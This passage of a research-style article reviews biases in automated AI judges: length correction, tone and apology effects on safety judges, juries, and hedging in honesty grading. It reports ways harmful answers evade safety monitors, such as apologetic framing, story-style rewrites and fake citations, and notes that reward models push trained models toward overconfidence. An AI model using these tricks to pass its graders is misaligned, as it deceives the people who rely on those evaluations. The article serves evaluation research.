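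Even 12.2% is more than three times the raw score. The trick wouldn't help in this form, because the intact answers of various GPT-4 versions scored 30% to 38% after correction. But it exposes a general weakness, which is that the correction offsets some of the losses whenever the losing answers are also the short ones, for whatever reason.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena corrects human votes in a similar way. It ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference between the two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, added terms for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

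log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

For length, the style difference is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' lengths in tokens (word fragments). It is then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, the difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would give the same value for both pairs, because each has a gap of 20 tokens.

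Length had a coefficient of 0.249 in the regression, so the longer of two answers from equally strong models would win about 56% of the time if the difference in length was one standard deviation. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

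The site, now called Arena, still uses style control and has extended it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose. The length coefficient barely changed, at 0.238. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added terms in May 2026 for two biases in votes from a new type of comparison. One bias favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

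These coefficients don't carry over between kinds of task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and went back to uncorrected scores as the default for search while it studied the difference. A coefficient estimated on everyday questions is therefore a poor guide to how length affects a judge's scores for refusals or long agent transcripts.

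### How evaluators use length control now

In 2026, researchers who train models often publish raw and length-corrected win rates side by side, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does for AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's successor has a built-in option to correct for length, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores with and without it. Each pair of scores is based on the same answers and verdicts, so any difference between the two comes from the correction.

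Length control can change win rates only slightly. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the raw and length-corrected win rates were within one or two points of each other, which is about what one would expect because a translation can't get much longer than its source. The paper also gives a minimum of roughly 400 items per comparison, more than many safety tests have for one category of harm.

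Length control also changes only the overall win rate, not the judge's decision on any single item, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out. If a judge passes a dangerous answer because it is long, the answer still passes after the correction. The study also tested two versions of length control with three judges. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B in every case, although its answers were longer. For another pair of models, the ranking depended on the judge and the version of length control.

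Length control also does not correct for judges that make more mistakes on long texts. A judge with no preference for length can still overlook a false claim deep in a long text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer on three of the datasets, but did not fall consistently on the other three.

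### Does length cause the verdict?

The corrected win rate has a causal interpretation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues assume that the choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the quality of the answer, and indirectly, through its length. Setting the length term to zero is supposed to remove only the indirect effect.

This works only if nothing else makes answers both longer and better. Otherwise φ also includes the value of the extra content, and the correction removes that value along with any bias. The earlier experiments with concise and detailed answers suggest that this is common. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem with style control and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct.

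In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers to choose between them. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A regression on data like these has almost no information with which to separate the effect of quality from that of length.

The researchers therefore reversed the length difference. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the weaker one regenerated to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 new choices. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, but they chose it 43.7% of the time when it was the shorter one.

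If length helps the longer answer equally in both rounds and nothing else changes, half of the drop, 13.3 points, is the effect of length. The excellent answers would then win 57% of comparisons at equal length, and length would account for about two thirds of their original advantage. This estimate is rough, and the share of the advantage that length doesn't explain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Yang, Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful. A longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, so lengthening the weaker answer may have improved it.

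### Questions that call for long answers

A length correction that suits one question can be wrong for another. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult idea often wants a fairly long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot probably wants a sentence. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* by training several reward models on human choices between answers and comparing the models' errors.

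| Reward model | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Uniform correction, by rebalancing the data | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| Uniform correction, by changing the model | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Correction that depends on the question | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

The two uniform corrections reduced errors on one group of pairs but more than doubled them on the other. The adaptive model computes separate scores for quality and length, and a third component sets the weight given to length based on the question.

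Overall accuracy is a fairer measure than the error rates for the two groups. Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by the relative length of the answer people chose and the one they rejected, and a reward model that stops favouring long answers will almost inevitably do worse where people chose the longer one. Uniform correction lowered overall accuracy by three to four points, while the adaptive version raised it by one. But accuracy here is measured against human choices, so any undue preference for length among the raters counts as correct.

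Uniform correction can do better on other data. Huang and colleagues tested a method that needs no retraining. It takes a large set of scored answers, estimates the average reward at each length, and subtracts the difference that length alone would predict. Suppose 100-word answers average 2.0 and 300-word answers average 2.6. If one 100-word answer scores 2.1 and one 300-word answer scores 2.5, the longer answer leads by 0.4. Length alone predicts a lead of 0.6, so after correction the shorter answer leads by 0.2.

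Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, by 3.11 points on average, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. The corrected rewards were also better for training. Huang and colleagues used them to train a version of Llama 3, which then averaged 61.9 on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 60.5 for the same model trained on the original rewards. (It had scored 62.7 before either kind of training.)

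The method assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones. RewardBench results can't establish this for other data, because the method's benefit depends on how length and quality are related in RewardBench's pairs. The average score can also rise even if the score on one of the benchmark's four parts, such as safety, falls. Huang and colleagues allow for cases where the assumption fails by adding a constant that determines how much of the estimated bias to subtract. Someone still has to choose the constant, and can't determine the right value from the scores alone.

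### When length is part of the behaviour

Length control is harder for safety scores because the behaviour being tested often determines the length of the answer. A model that declines to write the chemtrail tweets from the first section may answer in a sentence or two, while one that complies has to write ten tweets.

In an invented example, a developer sends 100 harmful requests to two checkpoints. The old one refuses every time, in about 40 words. The new one refuses 60 requests in the same way but complies with the other 40, in about 400 words. A good safety judge comparing each pair of answers has no preference between two refusals and picks the compliant answer over a refusal only 5% of the time.

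| Requests | New checkpoint's answer compared with the old one's | New checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (both refuse) | same length | 50% |
| 40 (only the new one complies) | 360 words longer | 5% |
| All 100 | 144 words longer on average | 32% |

The raw win rate of 32% correctly indicates that the new checkpoint is less safe. For simplicity, suppose we apply length control without the instruction term or the penalty on φ. The new checkpoint wins half the time when the answers are equally long, so α is 0, and the regression attributes all the losses to length, with a φ of about −3. The corrected score is the predicted win rate at equal length, which is 50%. That score means the two checkpoints are equally safe, even though the new one has started helping with 40 of every 100 harmful requests.

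With the penalty on φ, the score would be between 32% and 50%, just as the truncated answers' score was between their raw score and the fully corrected one. In the opposite error, a checkpoint that has learned to refuse harmful requests would lose some or all of the credit for it.

In this example, length may have no effect on the judge's verdicts. The judge would presumably have passed a 400-word refusal and failed a 40-word recipe for a poison. Length predicts its verdicts only because compliant answers are long, so a φ of −3 is not evidence that the judge penalizes answers for being long.

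Honesty scores have the same problem. In the earlier example of the file that failed to load, the honest answer is much shorter than the invented summary. If a new checkpoint invents more summaries, its answers get longer and less honest, and length control would hide part of the decline in honesty. Regressing pointwise scores on length would have the same effect as length control in pairwise judging.

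Style features other than length can also be part of the behaviour being measured. LMSYS suggests that style control could include "common words associated with refusal". That might be reasonable on a chat leaderboard, but in a safety evaluation it would come close to removing the behaviour being measured. A milder example appears in Arena's *sentiment control* data, where very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A correction for tone would attribute the chatbot's success in following that request to style.

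We don't know how much length control distorts real safety scores. AlpacaEval and Arena measure general preference, and refusals of harmful requests make up a small part of their data. The distortion should be smaller for models that explain their refusals at length or offer a safe alternative, because their refusals are closer in length to their compliant answers.

One way to avoid this is to estimate the length effect only from answers that behave the same way. An evaluator could pad some refusals with redundant sentences, compare them with the originals, and use the resulting φ instead of the one from the regression. If the judge slightly preferred longer refusals, with a φ of 0.3, the corrected win rate in the example would be 31.5% instead of 50%, so the real decline in safety would still be visible. This assumes that padding affects the judge equally in refusals and in compliant answers,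 which the evaluator can check by padding some compliant answers too.

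## Do safety judges respond to tone as well as content?

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who ran the apology test described earlier, also gave safety judges padded answers. The extra length barely changed the judges' scores. An apology had a much larger effect, and with one judge it determined almost every verdict.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. The judges date from 2023 or 2024, so their individual results are out of date, but the design is still useful. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five models answered them, and the researchers grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. Three people labelled which answer in each pair was safer, and the majority decided, except that two specialists labelled each of the 1,152 pairs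 about child sexual abuse material.

In the first test, as in the apology example, the judge compares an answer with an altered copy of that answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks the altered copy minus the percentage in which it picks the original.

The second test is closer to a real evaluation. The researchers alter all of one model's answers and measure how many points its win rate against a different model changes. They then do the same for the other model and average the two changes.

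| Judge | Agreement with humans | Apology: copy test | Apology: change in win rate | Added length: copy test | Added length: change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
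| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

### Apologies

GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy almost every time, for a net score of 97 to 98%. The apology in this test may signal to a reader that the content is objectionable, but although it is worded as a refusal, the response still gives the user everything they asked for.

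The same judge's win rates moved by only 15 points in the second test, the largest change for any judge. The two results are compatible because the copy test measures how consistently a judge breaks a tie, not how much weight it gives the apology. A judge that gave apologies a tiny weight but never declared a tie would score close to 100 on that test.

Fifteen points is still a lot, enough to take a model from an even 50% to 65% without removing any harmful content. The effect could be larger between two checkpoints of the same model.

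The direction of the effect also varies. Command R preferred answers without the apology in both tests, and Command R Plus hardly reacted to it. The fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points and never raised them, while the closing offer of help moved them by 2 points at most. Order mattered more than any change of wording, with Claude 3 Haiku's win rates moving by 29 points depending on which answer came first. The figures for wording changes average over both orders, so they don't include this effect.

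### Why added length had so little effect

In the copy test, seven of the 11 judges leaned against the longer version, although many people would expect a judge to mistake a long answer for a careful one. In the second test, every judge's win rates moved by less than 2.5 points, and most moved by a point or less. Rerunning some judges on identical answers moved win rates by up to 0.6 points, so many of these changes are barely distinguishable from noise.

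This doesn't contradict the length bias found in general quality judging, partly because these judges are scoring safety instead. A fuller answer is usually more useful to someone asking for advice, but extra words don't make a harmful answer safer, and extra detail can make it more harmful.

The added text also differed, because Command R wrote the longer versions with instructions to keep the meaning and add no new information. If judges of general quality mainly reward the information in long answers, as Hu and colleagues propose, such padding should have little effect in either setting.

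The judges' prompt may have helped them on the length test. It contained two worked examples, and the second pairs an answer with a longer paraphrase of itself and gives the correct verdict as a tie, which is almost identical to the test. Neither example covers a misleading apology, so the contrast between the two features is probably exaggerated.

Some of the preference against longer versions may be correct. In the chemtrail example, the rewrite changes "our skies" to "our beautiful, blue skies", which arguably makes it more effective propaganda.

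Some evidence from human raters suggests that "better" and "safer" are separate questions. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between medical answers. The clinicians also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of their choices than the accuracy and harmlessness ratings did. The regression doesn't isolate length, and a complete answer may well be a better one. Still, the result shows how length could sway a verdict on overall quality without affecting a separate verdict on harm.

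Later studies of length in safety judging provide limited evidence. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares two training methods, one of which produced much longer refusals than the other. Both sets of refusals got the same average harm score, but 96.3% of the 998 refusals in the analysis had the safest possible score, so longer refusals had almost no room to score better.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer judges on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict 77% of the time with lengthened answers and 68% with repeated, unaltered ones. On FORTRESS, the figures were 65% and 83%. Lengthening seems to help on HarmBench and hurt on FORTRESS, but this may be noise, as each test used only about ten answers. When blank lines, spacing and indentation were changed instead, the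 judges did worse than with lengthened answers on HarmBench and better on FORTRESS.

### Rewriting the whole answer

Adding an apology is a rather artificial change, since models more often differ in their overall style of writing. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how such differences affect four judges built specifically to detect harm. A language model rewrote each of 50 harmful and 50 safe answers as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals 99 to 100% of the time.

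Bullet points slightly improved all four judges' accuracy. The news style raised the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's own judge missed from 12% to 24%, but hardly affected the other three judges. The narrative style had the largest effect.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | Safe answers flagged: original | Safe answers flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
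| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three judges missed more harm, with increases of 24, 20 and 10 percentage points. These increases come from small numbers of answers, five in WildGuard's case. The human labels were only "harmful" or "safe", so they wouldn't show whether a rewrite left an answer harmful but less detailed.

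The same three judges also flagged fewer safe answers. They became more lenient towards harmful and safe answers alike, and both changes raise a model's safety score. HarmBench's judge labelled 45 of the 100 original answers safe, 39 of them correctly. After the rewrite, it labelled 61 safe, 43 of them correctly. A model that started writing its answers as stories would therefore score 16 points safer with this judge, although people would still call half its answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter instead.

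Rewriting answers also changed verdicts on less obviously dangerous material. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026) took 300 answers to requests such as those for financial advice or hiring decisions, and made ten versions of each that varied in formality, confidence, structure and length. Six judges decided whether each version was safe.

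GPT-4o mini's verdicts on different versions of an answer matched 98.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-4o mini called nearly everything safe, so most of its verdicts would have matched anyway. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Haiku scored 0.65 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.13.

Alpha can be unstable when one label is this common, so an alpha of 0.13 doesn't prove that style affected GPT-4o mini's judgments. Some of the rewrites may also have changed how safe the advice was. A confident recommendation to approve a loan is riskier than a tentative one based on the same facts, so perhaps a judge should treat them differently.

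### Agreement with people does not ensure robustness

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, they couldn't have used that check to find the judges least affected by apologies. GPT-4o mini agreed with people 69% of the time, close to the top score of 71%. Yet an apology moved its win rates by 12 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%.

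This is likely because safe answers often begin with an apology. Suppose 80% of the safe answers in a labelled dataset apologise and hardly any of the harmful ones do. A judge that only looked for apologies would match the human labels most of the time, and we couldn't use the dataset to tell it apart from a judge that assessed the content. The two judges would differ when a model apologised and then complied, or refused without apologising.

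Robustness isn't enough either, since a judge that declared every pair a tie would score a perfect 0 in both tests but be useless. A developer needs both measurements, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat as complementary.

Their agreement figures also probably make all the judges look worse, because judges and annotators had different instructions for ties. Judges were told to declare a tie when two answers were equally safe. Annotators were encouraged to choose the higher-quality answer in that case, and to declare a tie only if the answers were very similar. If two refusals were equally firm but one was better written, a judge and an annotator could disagree even though both had followed their instructions.

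### What grading instructions can change

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that eight safety judges differed greatly in their sensitivity to tone. The grading instructions also made a large difference, so better instructions are an obvious remedy.

Instructions also affect scores in ways nobody intends. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them to score six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. It judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt.

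Most of the variation came from prompts that used the same method in different words, though some prompts also differed in method, for instance by asking the judge to assess each claim separately before reaching a verdict. Rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. It had much less effect on GPT-4.1, whose rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2% across all 12 prompts.

Copyright requests account for much of this. The share of answers called harmful changed by 39.6 points in that category and by at most 5.4 in any other. Whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric counts as harmful is debatable, so a slightly stricter prompt can change many verdicts. Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so couldn't say which prompt was most accurate.

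Judges are much less responsive to instructions that contradict their usual safety standards. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered safety policies, such as ones that permitted sexual content or forbade even neutral information about a sensitive topic. The judges mostly kept applying their usual standards. They did use new facts, though. Explaining unfamiliar slang in a request raised their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06.

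These findings are consistent with each other if instructions mainly affect how strict a judge is in borderline cases and what it takes into account, and have little effect on its criteria for harm. A judge can disregard tone without changing those criteria, which may be why that instruction is easier to follow than a new policy. This is a guess, because none of these studies directly compared the two kinds of instruction.

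### Juries of several judges

Another remedy is to have several judges vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries: all the larger models, all the smaller ones, and a "strong" jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the strong jury's members for their agreement with people or their robustness, and paired Claude with Llama because they tended to favour answers in opposite positions.

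The strong jury was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive than a typical single judge, but apologies and answer order still affected it. All three juries agreed with people 70 to 71% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. The researchers appear to have chosen the strong jury using the same data they tested it on, so it might do worse on new answers.

Voting cancels a bias only when the judges don't share it. Llama 3 70B chose the apologetic copy in at least 66% of comparisons and Claude 3 Sonnet in at least 46%. Even if their choices were independent, both would choose it at least 30% of the time and outvote Command R Plus.

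Judges' mistakes are usually not independent. Statisticians express the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The jury is equivalent to k independent judges if r is 0, and to only one if r is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. On that dataset the jury was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best single judge beat the jury, although nobody would have known in advance which judge that was.

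The overlap was even greater for strong judges on safety questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave 300 pairs from a safety dataset to three judges from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 68.0% of the time, while the individual judges averaged 71%. Some of this overlap may come from mislabelled pairs, where judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong.

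Adding weaker judges helped a little. A jury of six strong models and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges and was right 71.3% of the time.

Judges may also disagree about what they are measuring. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges' safety verdicts on English answers. Agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for requests about violence and other overt harms, but −0.04, no better than chance, for advice and automated decisions. A jury's verdict on advice and automated decisions therefore depends heavily on which judges are included.

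None of these three later studies measured whether a jury is less sensitive to tone than its members. The older results suggest that mixing model families isn't enough. Nine of the 11 judges in the copy test favoured apologies, so 156 of the 165 possible three-judge juries would have a majority with that bias.

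## Do honesty judges mistake confidence for correctness?

An honesty judge can't always ignore "I'm not sure" the way a safety judge should ignore an apology, because admitting uncertainty is part of being honest. Whether the phrase should affect the score depends on what the score measures, and evaluators use "honesty" to mean at least three different things.

### What an honesty score can measure

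Suppose a model states that a bridge opened in 1932. The statement may be true or false, and the model may or may not believe it, in the loose sense that it gives the same date whenever someone asks neutrally. The model's confidence also may or may not match its accuracy. Nearly all the dates it states without hedging should be right, while more of the dates it qualifies with "probably" can be wrong.

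A model that repeats a wrong date it learned is inaccurate but isn't lying, whereas one that gives a date it doesn't believe is lying even if the date is right.

A judge with a reference answer can check whether a statement is true. Without one, it has to rely on its own knowledge, which may explain why GPT-4o mini deducted so little for false facts in the SOS-Bench work. A reference answer doesn't show what the model being judged believes, because checking that requires other answers from the same model. A judge also can't tell from one answer whether "I'm 70% sure" is the right level of confidence. An evaluator has to collect many such claims and check that about 70% of them are true.

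*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures belief by asking about the same fact in two ways. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement. Other prompts ask about it neutrally, at least three times. A judge extracts the claim from each response, and a script checks whether the claims match. The researchers found that having the judge compare the responses directly was unreliable. On 150 examples, the automated result agreed with hand labelling 86.4% of the time.

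Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. The models date from 2025 or before, but the result supports the earlier objection to SOS-Bench's use of world knowledge as a measure of honesty.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

Checking truth against a reference answer should be the easiest of these tasks. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test whether confident or uncertain wording affects how judges do it. The researchers started with 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked correct or incorrect. Half came from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". People then checked that the new versions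 read naturally.

The judge saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and had to mark that version correct or incorrect. The versions are worded differently but make the same factual claim, so the verdict should stay the same. These are the percentages of right verdicts that five now-obsolete judges gave on GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Correct answers: neutral | Correct: confident | Correct: hedged | Wrong answers: neutral | Wrong: confident | Wrong: hedged |
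|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 61.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since GPT-4o lost 19 points and GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more lenient.

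Hedges also made four of the five judges reject more of the wrong answers, so these judges mainly became stricter. This can lower a model's score a lot. GPT-4 answered 84.4% of the questions correctly. Based on the figures in the table, its score would fall from 81% with neutral wording to 64% with hedges if GPT-4o were the judge, and from 88% to 42% if Llama-3-8B were.

Correct answers also lost up to 5 points when they used confident phrases instead of neutral wording, so the judges didn't simply prefer confidence. Perhaps any remark about certainty makes an answer look less like the reference. On this evidence, the judges were more likely to mistake doubt for error than confidence for correctness.

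Human accuracy hardly changed with the wording. Nine people marked 100 answers, with three people assigned to each type of wording. They were right 87.3% of the time on neutral and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy, also measured over correct and wrong answers combined, fell from about 90% to 80% on the whole benchmark. The human test was small, so it could have missed an effect of a few points. People also agreed with each other somewhat less on the hedged answers.

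Some of the judges' rejections may be defensible. One of the hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", nearly withdraws the answer that follows. A judge that must choose between "correct" and "incorrect" cannot record this qualification.

### Choosing between a hedged answer and a confident one

EMBER also has 823 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction correctly. The judge has no reference answer for these pairs. EMBER runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. These are the percentages of verdicts that favored the correct answer.

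| Judge | Both neutral | Correct hedged, wrong neutral | Correct hedged, wrong confident | Correct neutral, wrong hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 96.2 |

A hedged correct answer did slightly better against a confident wrong answer than against a neutral wrong one, which again suggests that the judges penalized both hedges and expressions of confidence.

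A judge that is robust to hedging when it compares two answers may not be when it judges single answers, and vice versa. When the correct answer was hedged, Llama-3-70B lost 16.5 points in paired comparisons but only 3 on single answers, while GPT-4o lost 5 points in paired comparisons and 19 on single answers. When both answers in a pair contained hedges, every judge's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its neutral score. The bias therefore matters most when two models hedge at different rates, as two checkpoints might.

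In a further test, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. This is an extreme case because the hedges were unrelated to whether GPT-4o was likely to be wrong.

### Newer judges and reward models

Stronger judges from 2025 and 2026 are less sensitive to confident wording. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 351 pairs of answers with human preference labels, making the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. After the rewrite, 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 10.3% for o4-mini and 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate was 68.4% for Prometheus, an older model trained specifically to judge.

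Even the lower figures may overstate the bias, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points in accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. Much of Claude's apparent sensitivity to the biases is probably instability on close pairs.

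Yin and colleagues tested three judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question paired a tentative correct answer with an assertive wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The study didn't include a version with neutral wording, so it can't show how many of the errors were due to tone. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so the judges may have been trained on its answers, which would make tone less likely to sway them. They might do worse on questions they can't answer themselves.

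Fake citations had a much larger effect. When the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, accuracy was 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma. Warning the judges in advance raised accuracy to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Asking them to review their own verdicts helped less. Of the 106 pairs that Claude first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review only 28. In a typical failure, the judge recognized during its review that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

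Reward models remain more sensitive to hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers made four recent reward models 23 to 31 points less likely to score the correct answer above a wrong one. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time. On maths questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

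The researchers removed most of this penalty without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and used the difference as a "hedging direction". Removing the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score brought the average penalty for the four models to within 2 points of zero. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so evaluators can't use it on a judge available only through an API.

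*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that biased reward models give the models trained on them an incentive to replace hedges with confident wording, whether or not those models are certain. If the judge has the same bias, it gives a checkpoint trained this way a higher score for becoming overconfident.

### When a hedge should cost points

A judge can be right to mark down a hedged answer. If the rubric measures usefulness, a direct correct answer is usually better than one that leaves the user to check. Some of EMBER's pairs involve tasks such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, where doubt suggests a lack of basic competence. Commitment is also a criterion in some rubrics. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scoring job interviews gave confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. An employer might want a candidate to commit to a plan,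 although some of those hedges may just be a habit of speech.

Fein and colleagues propose a ranking for reward models that are competent at the task:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

The argument from usefulness can justify giving a correct answer a lower score because it hedges. It can't justify scoring a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, as the weaker EMBER judges and the reward models often did. Nor can it justify the single-answer results in EMBER, where the judges only had to say whether each answer was correct.

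An evaluator can avoid the conflict by scoring correctness and confidence separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a grader prompt that instructs the judge to ignore "linguistic cues" when marking correctness. The evaluator can then compare the model's expressed confidence with the correctness marks over many questions.

### Sycophancy graders

Graders for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, can also confuse tone with substance. Suppose a user says that colleagues humiliated them for believing the earth is flat. A good answer can sympathize with the user while saying clearly that the earth is not flat, but a grader that mistakes sympathy for agreement would mark it down.

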